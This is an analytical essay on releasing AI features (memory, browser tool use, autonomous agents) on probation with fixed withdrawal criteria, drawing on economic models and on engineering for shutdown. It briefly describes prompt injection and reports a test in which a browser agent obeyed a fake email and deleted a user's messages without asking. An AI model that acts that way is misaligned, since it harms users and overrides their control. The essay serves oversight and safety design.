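# Releasing Frontier AI Features on Probation, with a Right to Withdraw Them

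## What a probationary release is

A probationary release gives users a new AI capability for a limited period, under published conditions for withdrawing it, and ends with a decision on whether to keep it. It resembles probation in employment, where a new hire works for some months before the employer confirms the post, and the laws parliaments sometimes pass that lapse unless they vote again. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), keep adding capabilities to products people already use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly with no end date. For example, an assistant that only answered questions may start to keep notes on its users, shop for them, or work on a task overnight.

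A workable definition of a probationary release has four parts: a trial period, withdrawal criteria, a reversal right and an expiry default. In an invented example, a company adds long-term memory to its assistant on March 1 and announces a 90-day trial period, through May 29. Before launch, it publishes its withdrawal criteria: it will remove memory if reviewers find one user's details in another user's conversation even once, or if more than 1 in 1,000 sampled conversations contain something the user had asked the assistant to forget. It gives the reversal right to the head of its safety team, who can order the removal without the product team's agreement. Its expiry default, the rule for what happens if the trial ends without a decision, is that memory switches off.

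The default could instead be that memory stays on unless someone objects. That would be a weaker probation, but users would still know the rule in advance. A release counts as probationary only if all four parts are in writing before launch. Otherwise nearly every product launch would qualify, because any company can withdraw its own feature whenever it likes, and any feature without an end date stays by default. The timing matters most for the criteria, because a company that picks its threshold in week ten already knows which thresholds the feature would pass.

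### Memory, tool use and autonomy

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Memory is software around the model that stores facts about the user, picks out those relevant to a new question, and gives them to the model with the question. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, saved a note mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. A year later the company added a background process that compiles a picture of the user from past chats without any request from the user. The current version, which Digital Applied's *ChatGPT 'Dreaming V3' Memory* (2026) dates to June 4, 2026, also revises old entries, so that "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore" once the trip is over.

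To use a tool, a model writes a structured request, called a tool call. Ordinary software carries it out, for instance by opening a web page or an email, and returns the result to the model as text. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets Claude read pages, click links and fill in forms through the user's existing logins. Reading pages and emails also exposes the model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text, hoping the model will follow them.

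The model proposes an action, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. The less often this loop stops for a person, the more autonomous the system is. A cautious design requires the user to approve each step. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude in Chrome now passes each proposed action to a classifier, a separate model that blocks actions that don't match the user's request and lets the rest through. Users who prefer to approve actions themselves can switch this off.

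All three features live in the software around the model, so a company can remove any of them and leave the model running. In the 90-day example, withdrawal means that the software stops saving and inserting notes, while the same model goes on answering questions. Deciding what to do with the notes already saved is harder. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, treats such controls as separate from access to the model. It lists disabled tools, human approval before code runs, and time limits on autonomous operation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, administrators at business customers can already disable a plugin, which connects ChatGPT to other software, for one group of staff, and they manage access to models under a different setting. Probation doesn't cover the model's trained skill at using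 tools, which remains after a tool is switched off.

### Practices that resemble probation

Several common practices look like probation and lack some or all of its parts. The table describes each in its typical form.

| Practice | Trial period with an end date | Withdrawal criteria fixed before release | Named holder of a reversal right | Stated expiry default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | No | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
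| "Research preview" or "beta" label | No | No | No | No |
| A/B test | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Testing before release | No, users don't have the feature yet | No, only conditions for launch | No, only a power to block launch | No, but without a decision nothing launches |
| Routine retirement | No, the end date comes long after launch | No | No | No |

In a staged release, a company gives the feature to successively larger groups. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with small groups under strict monitoring, moves to verified commercial customers and then researchers, and ends with the public, with each stage supplying data for the next. Access only expands, so a company that gave memory to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone would be proceeding carefully, but nobody would ever have to decide whether to keep the feature. A company can combine the two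 approaches by expanding a probationary release in stages.

Beta and preview labels are easier to mistake for probation because they warn that a feature may vanish. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* defines a research preview as an early look at something the company is exploring and a beta as stable enough for regular use. It adds that Anthropic sometimes removes features that don't work out, but it attaches no date, criterion or decision-maker to either label. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, beta services come "as-is", with no warranty that they will ever become generally available. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement with business customers lets a customer leave if an update materially reduces what the service does, but not if the update affects a beta feature. These labels make it easier for a company to withdraw a feature, which a probation would need,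 but they don't commit the company to anything.

Labels also don't show how many people a feature reaches. In November 2026 OpenAI marked Wallet, a payment feature, as generally available while still rolling it out gradually to adult US subscribers on its Pro plan, according to *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of its release notes. A date attached to a preview can mark the start of billing rather than the end of the feature's trial. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous workspace agents in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI was offering "workspace agents", which carry out office tasks for teams, as a research preview that was free until May 6, 2026. Billing was due to start on that date, but OpenAI later moved the start to July 6 and made the agents generally available.

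An A/B test splits users at random, gives one group the new version and the other the old, and compares the results. If the company in the example found that users with the memory feature came back more often, it might keep the feature for that reason alone, even if the same test showed that the assistant had upset some of them by bringing up a divorce. Such a test could still provide excellent evidence for the decision on day 90. But companies often run these tests without telling the users, who then have no promise about how the test will end.

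During pre-release testing, only staff and invited testers have the feature, so there is no release to withdraw. The company may have strict pass marks, for example in its safety framework (its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards), but they only determine whether the feature is released. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, comes closer to probation. Its baseline practices for frontier models include deployment in "limited, experimental environments" before a company considers full deployment. The guidance calls this an emerging and less-explored safeguard, and specifies neither withdrawal criteria nor an expiry date.

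Routine retirement has a firm date, but the company picks it years into the product's life, usually because something newer has taken over. OpenAI plans to end ChatGPT's two older voice modes on December 11, 2026, because practically everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses the newer GPT-Live model. It plans to end custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users build themselves, on the same date for most affected Enterprise customers. OpenAI gave those customers three months' notice and a way to move their work to plugins, and customers with an approved deferral have until February 11, 2027. These retirements are not probation, but they suggest that a large company can plan the end of a popular feature.

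### The terms of three features in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory has none of the four parts, though OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* does describe a good set of personal controls. A user can switch memory off, correct it, delete items and, in some accounts, go back to the older list of saved memories. If a user turns off the setting that draws on past chats, OpenAI schedules the information taken from those chats to be deleted within 30 days. It may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Workplace administrators can manage memory for their staff. But each of these controls applies to only one account or workplace. OpenAI doesn't name anyone who could withdraw memory from everyone, or any result that would lead to withdrawal.

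Claude in Chrome, the tool-use example, has none of them either. Anthropic made it generally available on all paid plans in 2026, after a pilot and several wider stages. For enterprise customers, an owner must enable the current version, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, and administrators can restrict it to approved websites. In *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), Anthropic wanted the success rate of attacks "much closer to zero" before it widened access. It attached no number to that condition and gave no rate at which it would withdraw the extension.

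Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, looked most like a trial. A dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations, within limits that the user sets. OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026 for Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and as a beta that was off by default for Enterprise customers, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a reporter that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. For one month, use of dots didn't count towards plan allowances, but that time limit applied only to pricing. By November 20 OpenAI was testing dots on its $20-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents on its $20 per month Plus* (Dent, 2026). On December 2 it opened them to that plan worldwide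 and switched them on by default for Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The expansion took 64 days, less than the invented memory trial. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for overseeing their dots and for what the dots do. Neither the launch notes nor the terms included an end date, withdrawal criterion, named decision-maker or expiry default.

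As of December 5, 2026, neither these companies nor any other leading developer was known to have released a feature with all four parts. Thresholds may exist in internal plans or in technical documents, such as the appendix on dots that OpenAI added on launch day to a system card (its published safety report on a model). An internal threshold wouldn't meet the definition, because nobody outside the company could tell whether the company had kept to it.

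### The case for and the case against

The main argument for probation is that some harms appear only in use. Anthropic made this case for its browser pilot, saying that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious text appears there, and that attackers keep inventing new methods. Memory has the same problem, because a tester with a week-old account can't find out what two years of stored detail will do. The browser extension's record gives the argument some support. When the pilot began, 23.6% of test attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On an evaluation that dates from that time, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and on a harder set the rate with full safeguards was 0.3% for Fable 5 and zero for the other two. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the pilot, because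 Anthropic also trains its models on attacks from its own automated attackers and from outside testers, and it doesn't separate the effects of each source. But if real use does reveal problems that tests can't, it is better to find them while the company can still withdraw the feature.

However, users in a trial suffer the harm while the company learns from it. Anthropic gave its extension to 1,000 people when about one in nine test attacks still succeeded. In one test, before the new defences, Claude obeyed a fake security email and deleted the user's messages without asking. Withdrawing the extension the next day would not have restored them. Similarly, if a memory feature reveals someone's illness to the wrong person, withdrawing it on day 90 cannot undo the harm. The company may also never withdraw the feature. People come to rely on it, and each month of reliance makes it harder to remove,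 an effect known as lock-in. Two years after introducing memory, OpenAI was calling it "a critical part of the ChatGPT experience", in a product with hundreds of millions of users. A company whose users are that reliant on a feature by day 90 has a strong incentive to read a borderline result as a pass. If it does, the promise of withdrawal will mostly have helped a risky feature get released sooner.

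## Deciding whether a trial beats waiting or full release

A company with a new feature can release it to everyone, try it on a few users, or wait until it knows more. The best choice depends on how much damage a bad feature would do early on, how the company would find out, and how likely it is to act on what it finds. Economists have modelled such choices since the 1970s, at first for wild land and roads and more recently for AI. Their models leave out a great deal, and they reach different conclusions about small trials, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about where evidence of harm comes from.

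### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop wild land that can't be restored and whose future value is uncertain. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

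Suppose a dam would bring in 4 in its first period. In the second period it is equally likely to bring in 20 or lose 12, because the valley may turn out to be worth more left wild. The second period is worth 4 on average, so building now seems to be worth 8 and building later only 4. But if the planner will know the valley's value by the second period, waiting is worth 10, which is more than building now. The planner will build only if the dam would bring in 20, which happens half the time. The 6 that this information adds is the option value of waiting, or "quasi-option value" in Arrow and Fisher's term. The OECD explains that the idea applies when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

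Suppose the planner could remove the dam at no cost. Building at once would be worth 14, because the planner would collect the first 4 and still avoid the loss of 12. A choice that can be undone is worth more when information is still to come, which is the economic case for a right to withdraw. If the company can really remove a feature, as the planner can remove this dam, option value favours releasing it early.

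A permanent action can still be worth taking now. If the permanent dam brought in 7 in the first period, building at once would be worth 11 and would beat waiting. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected a critic by explaining that irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, but the planner still weighs costs and benefits as usual. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, this effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

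Fisher and Hanemann also distinguished information that arrives while the planner waits from information that only action can produce. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells off California to learn whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone felling it. If only action produces the information, the case for some early development is stronger, but how much depends on how quickly the first steps reveal the answer. They thought research could settle most environmental questions. AI features raise both kinds of question. Paid testers can attack a browser agent before release, but the effects of long-stored memories appear only in use.

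### When to launch and when to withdraw

The closest economic model to a probationary release is in *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; this is Emeric Henry, a different economist). In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The probability that it is good, given the evidence so far, is q. The process has two phases.

Before launch, testing costs money and produces noisy evidence, which tends to raise q if the product is good and lower it if the product is bad. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare abandons the product if q falls to s*, launches it if q rises to S*, and keeps testing in between. After launch, evidence keeps arriving, perhaps at a different speed. It has no direct cost, but a bad product does damage while the planner learns. If q falls to a third level, z*, the planner withdraws the product permanently.

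Henry and colleagues prove that z* lies between s* and S*, so the planner needs more confidence to launch a product than to keep it. Suppose a good product gains 10 a period and a bad one loses 30, so that the product breaks even at q = 0.75. At 0.74 it loses slightly on average, but withdrawal is final and the next evidence may be favourable, so the planner keeps the product until q is clearly lower. How much lower depends on how fast evidence arrives and how heavily the planner discounts the future. Before launch, the planner will keep testing at an even lower q, because testing costs money but doesn't expose the public to the product. For a probationary release, this means that the withdrawal criterion can reasonably be looser than the launch standard, as long as evidence keeps arriving and withdrawal stops the harm.

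By contrast, an unregulated firm in the model launches at once and never withdraws. It earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, so q doesn't matter to it. Testing costs money and can't raise its income, and withdrawal is never profitable, however bad the news. This result assumes that customers don't react to bad news, which Henry and colleagues defend for technical information that customers struggle to interpret. The assumption is too strong for a memory feature that upsets its own users, since they can cancel their subscriptions. It fits better when the harm falls on someone else, such as a person whose details the assistant reveals.

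A fixed withdrawal rule can also give the firm a reason to keep testing before launch. If the firm knows that a regulator will remove its product at a given level of q, launching just above that level risks an early withdrawal. Henry and colleagues compare this firm with one that must instead pay for the harm it causes, at a rate that would lead it to withdraw at the same point. When testing is cheap, the firm under the withdrawal rule launches later. On this reasoning, published withdrawal criteria could improve pre-release testing even if no product is ever withdrawn. But the model assumes that everyone sees the evidence, and AI companies keep most of their usage data to themselves, unlike drug companies, which have to reveal their trial results.

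### A worked example over two periods

Suppose a new feature is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. Under full release, a good feature is worth 10 per period and a bad one −30, so the expected value is 2 per period. There are two periods. After the first, a warning appears for 60% of bad features and 10% of good ones. The company acts on a warning with probability h, either by withdrawing a fully released feature or by not extending a trial.

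Warnings appear in 20% of cases. After a warning, the feature is probably bad, and a second period of full release would lose 14 on average. Acting on warnings therefore adds 0.2 × 14 × h, or 2.8h. Full release with a right to withdraw is worth 2 in each of the two periods plus this amount, or 4 + 2.8h. In a trial on 5% of users, the first period is worth only 0.1, so a trial followed by full release is worth 2.1 + 2.8h. If a bad feature costs 50 instead of 30, an average period of full release loses 2, and acting on warnings adds 5.2h. Not releasing the feature is worth zero.

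| Loss from a bad feature | Choice | Value | h = 1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Full release | 4 + 2.8h | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 5% trial, then full release | 2.1 + 2.8h | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | Full release | -4 + 5.2h | 1.2 | -1.4 | -4.0 |
| 50 | 5% trial, then full release | -2.1 + 5.2h | 3.1 | 0.5 | -2.1 |

With a loss of 30, the trial is worse than full release by 1.9 at every value of h, because the company denies the feature to 95% of users for a period and learns nothing extra. With a loss of 50, the trial is better by 1.9. The ranking changes at a loss of 40, where the first period of full release breaks even. So if h is the same either way, a small trial is better than full release when the expected early harm is larger than the expected early benefit.

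But h may well differ between a trial and full release, because lock-in can make a company much less likely to withdraw a feature from everyone than to end a small trial. Suppose the loss is 30 and the company would act on 90% of warnings after a trial but only 10% after full release. The trial is then worth 4.62 and full release 4.28. The gap has to be large for the trial to come out ahead, though. If the company would act on 30% of warnings after full release, full release is worth 4.84 and is ahead again.

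With a loss of 50, a trial is worse than no release if h is below about 0.4, so a company that would ignore more than about six warnings in ten should not release such a feature, even on trial. If it runs a trial anyway, most of the damage comes from the later full release that the trial helps justify.

### How much a small trial can reveal

All these figures rest on the generous assumption that a trial on 5% of users gives as good a warning as full release. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that the chance of noticing harm is proportional to use. A release to 5% of users then has a 5% chance of exposing a bad feature, while full release always exposes it.

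Gans finds that when a release can be reversed, the best choice is to release to everyone or to nobody. For the feature with a loss of 50, full release is worth 6 in his model and release to half the users is worth 2. These figures ignore discounting and assume, as he does, that there are no false alarms and that a planner acts on every warning. A trial on 5% of users loses 0.1, because a lack of warnings from so few users is too little evidence of safety to justify a wider release. Partial release can be best in his model only when it can't be reversed, because every early user then stays exposed if the feature proves harmful.

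In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that evidence arrives with time, no matter how few people use the technology. They model an economy with many sectors and a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. A planner would therefore start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others slowly, speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely.

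Their case for delay depends entirely on the risk of getting stuck with the technology. The planner weighs a sector's present gain against the product of three quantities: the probability of disaster, the probability that the sector can't switch back, and the resulting loss. If every sector could switch back, that product would be zero and there would be no reason to wait. Their example is the use of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to reverse even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. They also find that when potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly, because the damage grows with its capabilities.

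Suppose that, in the worked example, laboratory tests would give the same warning as the 5% trial. Waiting one period and then releasing the feature to everyone is worth 2 + 2.8h if the loss is 30, and -2 + 5.2h if it is 50. The trial is worth 0.1 more than waiting with the smaller loss and 0.1 less with the larger one. A trial on a few users therefore has little advantage over waiting unless it reveals something that laboratory tests would miss.

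*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes small trials look better than Gans does, because in its model the first few users reveal the most. In one version of its formula, the chance of learning something is the square root of the share of users included, so a 5% trial has a 22% chance of producing information, against 5% under Gans's assumption. The best policy in the model follows the same pattern as the worked example. If immediate release does more good than harm on average, the regulator allows it for everyone. Otherwise the regulator limits the first period to a test group, then uses the results to approve full release or order withdrawal.

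This policy works even if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator and keeps its beliefs private. Charging developers for the harm they cause works less well, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. But the result depends on being able to reverse the release. Otherwise, the regulator can only allow the feature or forbid it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of the limited rollout they describe.

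Which of these assumptions fits best depends on the feature, but the worked example shows roughly how well a trial has to perform. With the same loss of 50 and a company that acts on every warning, a trial that gave a warning in 41% of bad cases instead of 60% would do no better than full release. At 29%, it would do no better than keeping the feature back. The rarer the harm, the more users the trial needs to stay above these levels.

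### Rules that change what the company does

The analysis so far has mostly assumed that the regulator and the developer see the same evidence. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator who doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly, and who wants the rule whose worst possible outcome is best. Their solution is a fixed fee for taking part and a quota beyond which the developer must stop. Below the quota, the developer pays nothing extra for going further. If it finds bad news and wants to stop, the fee gives it no reason to continue, and the regulator would want it to stop too.

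The quota addresses a harder case, where the developer stays just optimistic enough to continue because no disaster has happened yet, but the regulator would have stopped on the same evidence. Without a quota, the regulator's worst-case losses can be unlimited.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that development is irreversible, that the developer always wants more of it than the regulator does, and that the regulator learns nothing as it proceeds. If the regulator does learn, the quota can change, but only when the regulator's own beliefs do. The equivalent in a probationary release would be a cap on users or permitted actions. Whoever holds the right to withdraw the feature would raise the cap only after seeing the evidence, not just because the product team had grown more confident.

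A power to withdraw can also discourage good projects. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that learns the true effect of an activity only if the firm goes ahead, when undoing the activity has a cost. In this model, an activity that looks beneficial on average should go ahead, and one that looks harmful should go ahead only if the cost of undoing it is low enough. The feature with a loss of 50 would be worth releasing if one period of full release revealed its true effect for certain and withdrawing it cost less than 30.

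When the threat of reversal would stop a firm from trying something that would benefit society on average, the regulator may do better by promising not to reopen its decision. This can happen only if the firm stands to gain less from the activity than society does. Even then, Ottaviani and Wickelgren prefer compensating the firm for a reversal or, in some cases, promising a more lenient standard for the later review. Outsiders would find it hard to check that the regulator kept to such a standard, though. Giving up review altogether seldom seems justified for a commercial AI feature, because the company keeps much of the gain and other people bear some of the harm.

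Ottaviani and Wickelgren find a further problem when the firm can influence the cost of reversal. The firm makes reversal more expensive than is best for society, because the regulator will then reverse less often. They mention Facebook, which began integrating its own platform with WhatsApp after buying it, which made a later break-up more expensive. In the worked example, this strategy would lower h. It works because the regulator in their model makes a new decision after seeing how much reversal would cost. Fixing the criterion before release weakens the motive, because the company gains nothing by raising the cost if the criterion doesn't change.

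The hardest problem for probation is whether the company will look for harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. After launch, a regulator can investigate, impose fines or ban the product. Figueroa and colleagues find that when the regulator's fines, powers and budget are set to make its decisions efficient, the firm doesn't investigate at all.

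A firm's reason for not investigating its product's harm depends on how much harm the regulator expects. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product without knowing how harmful it is, so the firm's research could only expose it to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is. The firm could produce that evidence and avoid the ban, but the fine would take all its profit. To get the firm to investigate, the regulator has to accept some inefficiency later, for example by banning products whose harm is unknown when the expected harm is modest, or by limiting fines when it is large.

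This reasoning assumes that the regulator can't investigate before launch and that nobody can easily modify the product once its harm is known. The second assumption is often false for software. A company that finds a fault in its memory feature may be able to repair it and relaunch, which gives it a better reason to look. But a probationary release can still discourage the company from looking if proof of harm is the only trigger for withdrawal, because the product team then benefits from not finding any. A rule that the feature expires unless there is good evidence for keeping it works more like the ban without proof, and gives the team a reason to collect data.

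### Which harms withdrawal can undo

The worked example also assumes that harm stops when the company withdraws the feature. Some harms more or less do, but others are irreversible, because they continue for people who have already suffered them or have already done all their damage. Suppose that the loss is 30 and that a bad feature keeps harming everyone who used it in the first period. Withdrawal after full release then saves nothing, so full release is worth 4 at best. A 5% trial limits the lasting harm to a few users and is worth about 2.1 + 2.6h. It beats full release when h exceeds about 0.73, even though the feature looks beneficial on average. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason for a small trial as well as for waiting.

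Memory can cause both harms that end when the feature is withdrawn and harms that don't. An assistant that keeps recommending restaurants near a user's old flat will stop when the company withdraws the feature. Deleting the notes as well removes the risk that they leak later, but it can't take back a detail that has already reached the wrong person. A 90-day trial has a fair chance of catching details that pass between accounts, but hardly any chance of catching a change that takes a year of daily use, such as growing dependence on the assistant's advice. For slow harms like this, the share of bad cases that produce a warning could easily be below the 29% needed to make a trial worthwhile in the example. A longer trial would help, but lock-in would grow in the meantime.

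Whether the effects of tool use can be undone depends on the action. A user can discard a draft email but can't recall one that a client has read. A deleted file may be recoverable from a recycling bin for a month, while a bank transfer to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within minutes. The company can make some actions reversible before the trial starts, for instance by moving files to the bin instead of erasing them or by holding payments for a day. Waiting is a strong alternative to a trial here because testers can imitate many of the attacks before release, and a trial would reveal only the cases they didn't think of.

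Greater autonomy makes both problems worse, because an agent can take many steps before anyone checks. If it misreads an instruction at midnight, by morning it may have cancelled a booking, emailed the guests and bought replacement tickets. Some of the people affected will not have agreed to the trial. Withdrawing the feature prevents further actions but doesn't undo the ones already taken.

A small trial also offers almost no protection against harm that a single user could cause. The worked example assumes that 5% of users produce 5% of the damage, which is reasonable for mistaken bookings. But if an agent could publish malicious code that other people's computers would download, one user might be enough to cause the whole loss. If one trial user could cause a loss of 50, the first period of the trial would lose 9.6 on average, and the trial followed by full release would be worth -11.6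 + 5.2h, a loss even if the company acted on every warning. The company would take on all of the early harm for a twentieth of the early benefit. For such an agent, limits on what each copy can do, such as blocking it from publishing code without a person's approval, matter far more than the number of users in the trial.

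## Making the feature removable

In the worked example, much of a trial's value depended on h, the chance that the company acts on a warning. Engineering can raise or lower that chance. If withdrawing a feature means a month of work and a thousand broken customer systems, the company will look hard for a reason to keep it. Preparing for withdrawal is easiest before launch, when nobody relies on the feature yet.

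### Corrections short of shutdown

A company can respond to a problem without removing the whole feature. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible responses into five kinds. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks from whole models, such as help with designing a pathogen, but the same responses suit a trial of a single feature.

| Kind of correction | Examples | Possible use in a feature trial |
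|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking some people or groups, or admitting only approved ones | Keep memory for staff testers and remove it for everyone else |
| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Allow a browser agent 20 actions an hour |
| Limits on capabilities | Filtering outputs, resetting sessions, preventing a model from setting itself new sub-goals | Make an agent stop for approval before each step |
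| Limits on uses | Banning high-stakes applications, restricting access to tools | Block payments but allow web searches |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market, cutting its power, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review | Switch the feature off for everyone |

A company can limit use of a feature while exempting some customers. In one of the report's invented cases, people use agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country, and the company restores an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. But exemptions can be risky too. In another invented case, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the question, and an automatic limit cuts off all but the essential customers. Those customers keep getting unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests until staff shut the model down completely.

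Milder corrections make it easier to act early, but in a probationary release they can also be used to avoid deciding whether to withdraw the feature. If one leaked detail is supposed to end the trial, a cap that halves the number of leaks doesn't justify continuing it.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, which they adapted from cybersecurity:

- Preparation: the company works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, agrees fallbacks with its customers and trains staff to follow a written plan.
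- Monitoring: it gathers evidence from repeated tests, user reports and the news, and staff separate real incidents from false alarms.
- Execution: it contains the damage and then repairs the cause. Closing an attacker's account is containment, while changing the model so that the attack no longer works is repair.
- Recovery: it restores service only after testing, ideally with outsiders, then compensates customers where appropriate and investigates why earlier checks missed the problem.

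Preparing to remove a feature includes writing contracts that allow its removal. A service agreement that guarantees a minimum uptime should exempt emergency withdrawals, or the company will be under pressure to restore a dangerous product.

O'Brien and colleagues also warn that later withdrawals may be harder than the early ones. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much other software depended on either. By day 90 of a trial, developers have had 30 times as long to build software that depends on the feature as they had with Galactica.

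### Removing memory

A memory feature needs two switches, one for saving new notes and one for giving stored notes to the model. With both off, new conversations start without any memory. Open conversations may already have some notes in the context window, the text the model can take into account, so staff also need a way to reset them.

Turning off a memory feature leaves the stored facts in place, along with any summaries the software derived from them. Suppose a user saved a list of her epilepsy medicines, and a background process later wrote that she avoids driving and prefers trains. Deleting the list leaves the summary, from which someone could still guess at her illness. The software can find and delete the summary only if it recorded which notes and chats the summary came from. Search indexes also hold copies in numerical form. The original chats remain too, so the same process can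 rebuild the profile from them if the company relaunches memory.

Logs and backups contain more copies of the notes. Companies commonly let old backups expire instead of editing them. If staff restore one before it expires, the deleted notes come back unless the software repeats the deletions. But investigators need some of the logs to find out whose details leaked, and a court may order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. A reasonable compromise is to keep a copy with restricted access and publish the date it will be deleted.

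Training on users' chats is the hardest part to undo. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so a detail such as a user's illness has no separate record that the company could delete. The company could retrain an earlier version without those chats, at great expense for a large model, or try "unlearning" methods, which are meant to suppress specific information but don't reliably remove every trace. It would spend far less by keeping all trial data out of training until the final decision.

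### Removing tool use

The off switch for a tool should sit in the software that carries out the model's requests, where it blocks every new action immediately, whatever the model writes. Hiding the tool from the model isn't enough, because the model may keep writing requests mid-conversation in the format it has been using.

Credentials remain valid after a tool is turned off. When a user connects a mailbox, the mail provider typically issues a token, a string of characters that lets the assistant in without the user's password. A thief could use this token to read the mail, so the company has to ask the provider to revoke it. Even then, some tokens keep working until they expire, often after about an hour. A browser extension that acts through the user's existing logins may have no token of its own to revoke, and the user stays logged in to those sites after removing it.

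Permissions also persist. An agent may have shared a folder with a stranger or created a rule that forwards certain emails. These changes are stored in another company's system, where the switch has no effect. If the company offering the feature revokes the mailbox token first, its own software can no longer delete the forwarding rule. It should normally block the model, let ordinary software reverse the recorded changes, and then revoke the tokens. If an attacker may already have the tokens, the company has to revoke them first, and users will have to delete the leftover rules themselves.

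After a company removes a feature, outside services connected to it may keep sending data to the assistant, and they still hold copies of whatever the assistant sent them. Customers' software that calls the feature will stop working. A company can give customers time to adapt to a planned removal. For example, OpenAI announced on June 3, 2026 that it would shut down Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, on November 30, and supplied a migration guide and two replacements. An emergency removal leaves no time to adapt, so customers' software should already have a tested response to the feature's absence, such as passing the task to a person.

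### Stopping autonomous work

A switch can immediately prevent new tasks from starting. A running agent stops when its software next checks the switch, which should be before every action. If 50,000 agents each take three actions a minute, a five-minute delay allows another 750,000 actions.

Some of those agents will stop halfway through a task. A travel-booking agent may have cancelled the old hotel without booking the new one, or a filing agent may have deleted original photos before checking the copies. Designers can limit this by dividing tasks into stages with safe stopping points and recording how to reverse each action. The company can then stop an agent immediately or let it reach the next safe point, and give the user a list of what it finished. The choice depends on why the company is withdrawing the feature. It should stop the agents immediately if attackers control them, because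 delay is dangerous, but an orderly stop probably does less harm if the agents are just making too many mistakes with restaurant bookings.

Scheduled jobs can keep running after a feature is withdrawn because they often run on a different system. If a user has asked an agent to pay an invoice every Friday, the payment will still go out unless staff cancel the job or the job checks whether the feature is switched off before it starts. When the feature is relaunched, weeks of missed jobs may all run at once. To prevent this, jobs that were due during the withdrawal should expire, and users can then choose which to renew.

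An agent may also have started other agents, and stopping the parent can leave them running without coordination. The company therefore needs a record of which agent started which. It can also issue permissions that lapse after, say, ten minutes unless a central server renews them, so that an agent missing from the record soon stops too. Neither measure stops a program that an agent has installed on an outside computer or closes an account it has opened elsewhere. For a trial, it is better to prevent agents from doing either.

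### Released weights

All these methods require the company to run the model itself. Some developers instead publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later delete the download page and stop hosting the model, but existing copies will keep running on other people's computers. A new licence doesn't help much, because the developer can't find most of the copies. Users can also build their own memory or tools around the model and remove its safeguards.

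O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because they consider restrictions on them "largely unenforceable." Stolen weights create the same problem. A company that wants to be able to withdraw a feature should run the trial on its own servers and publish the weights, if at all, only after deciding that it will never need to recall them.

### Flags, fallbacks and drills

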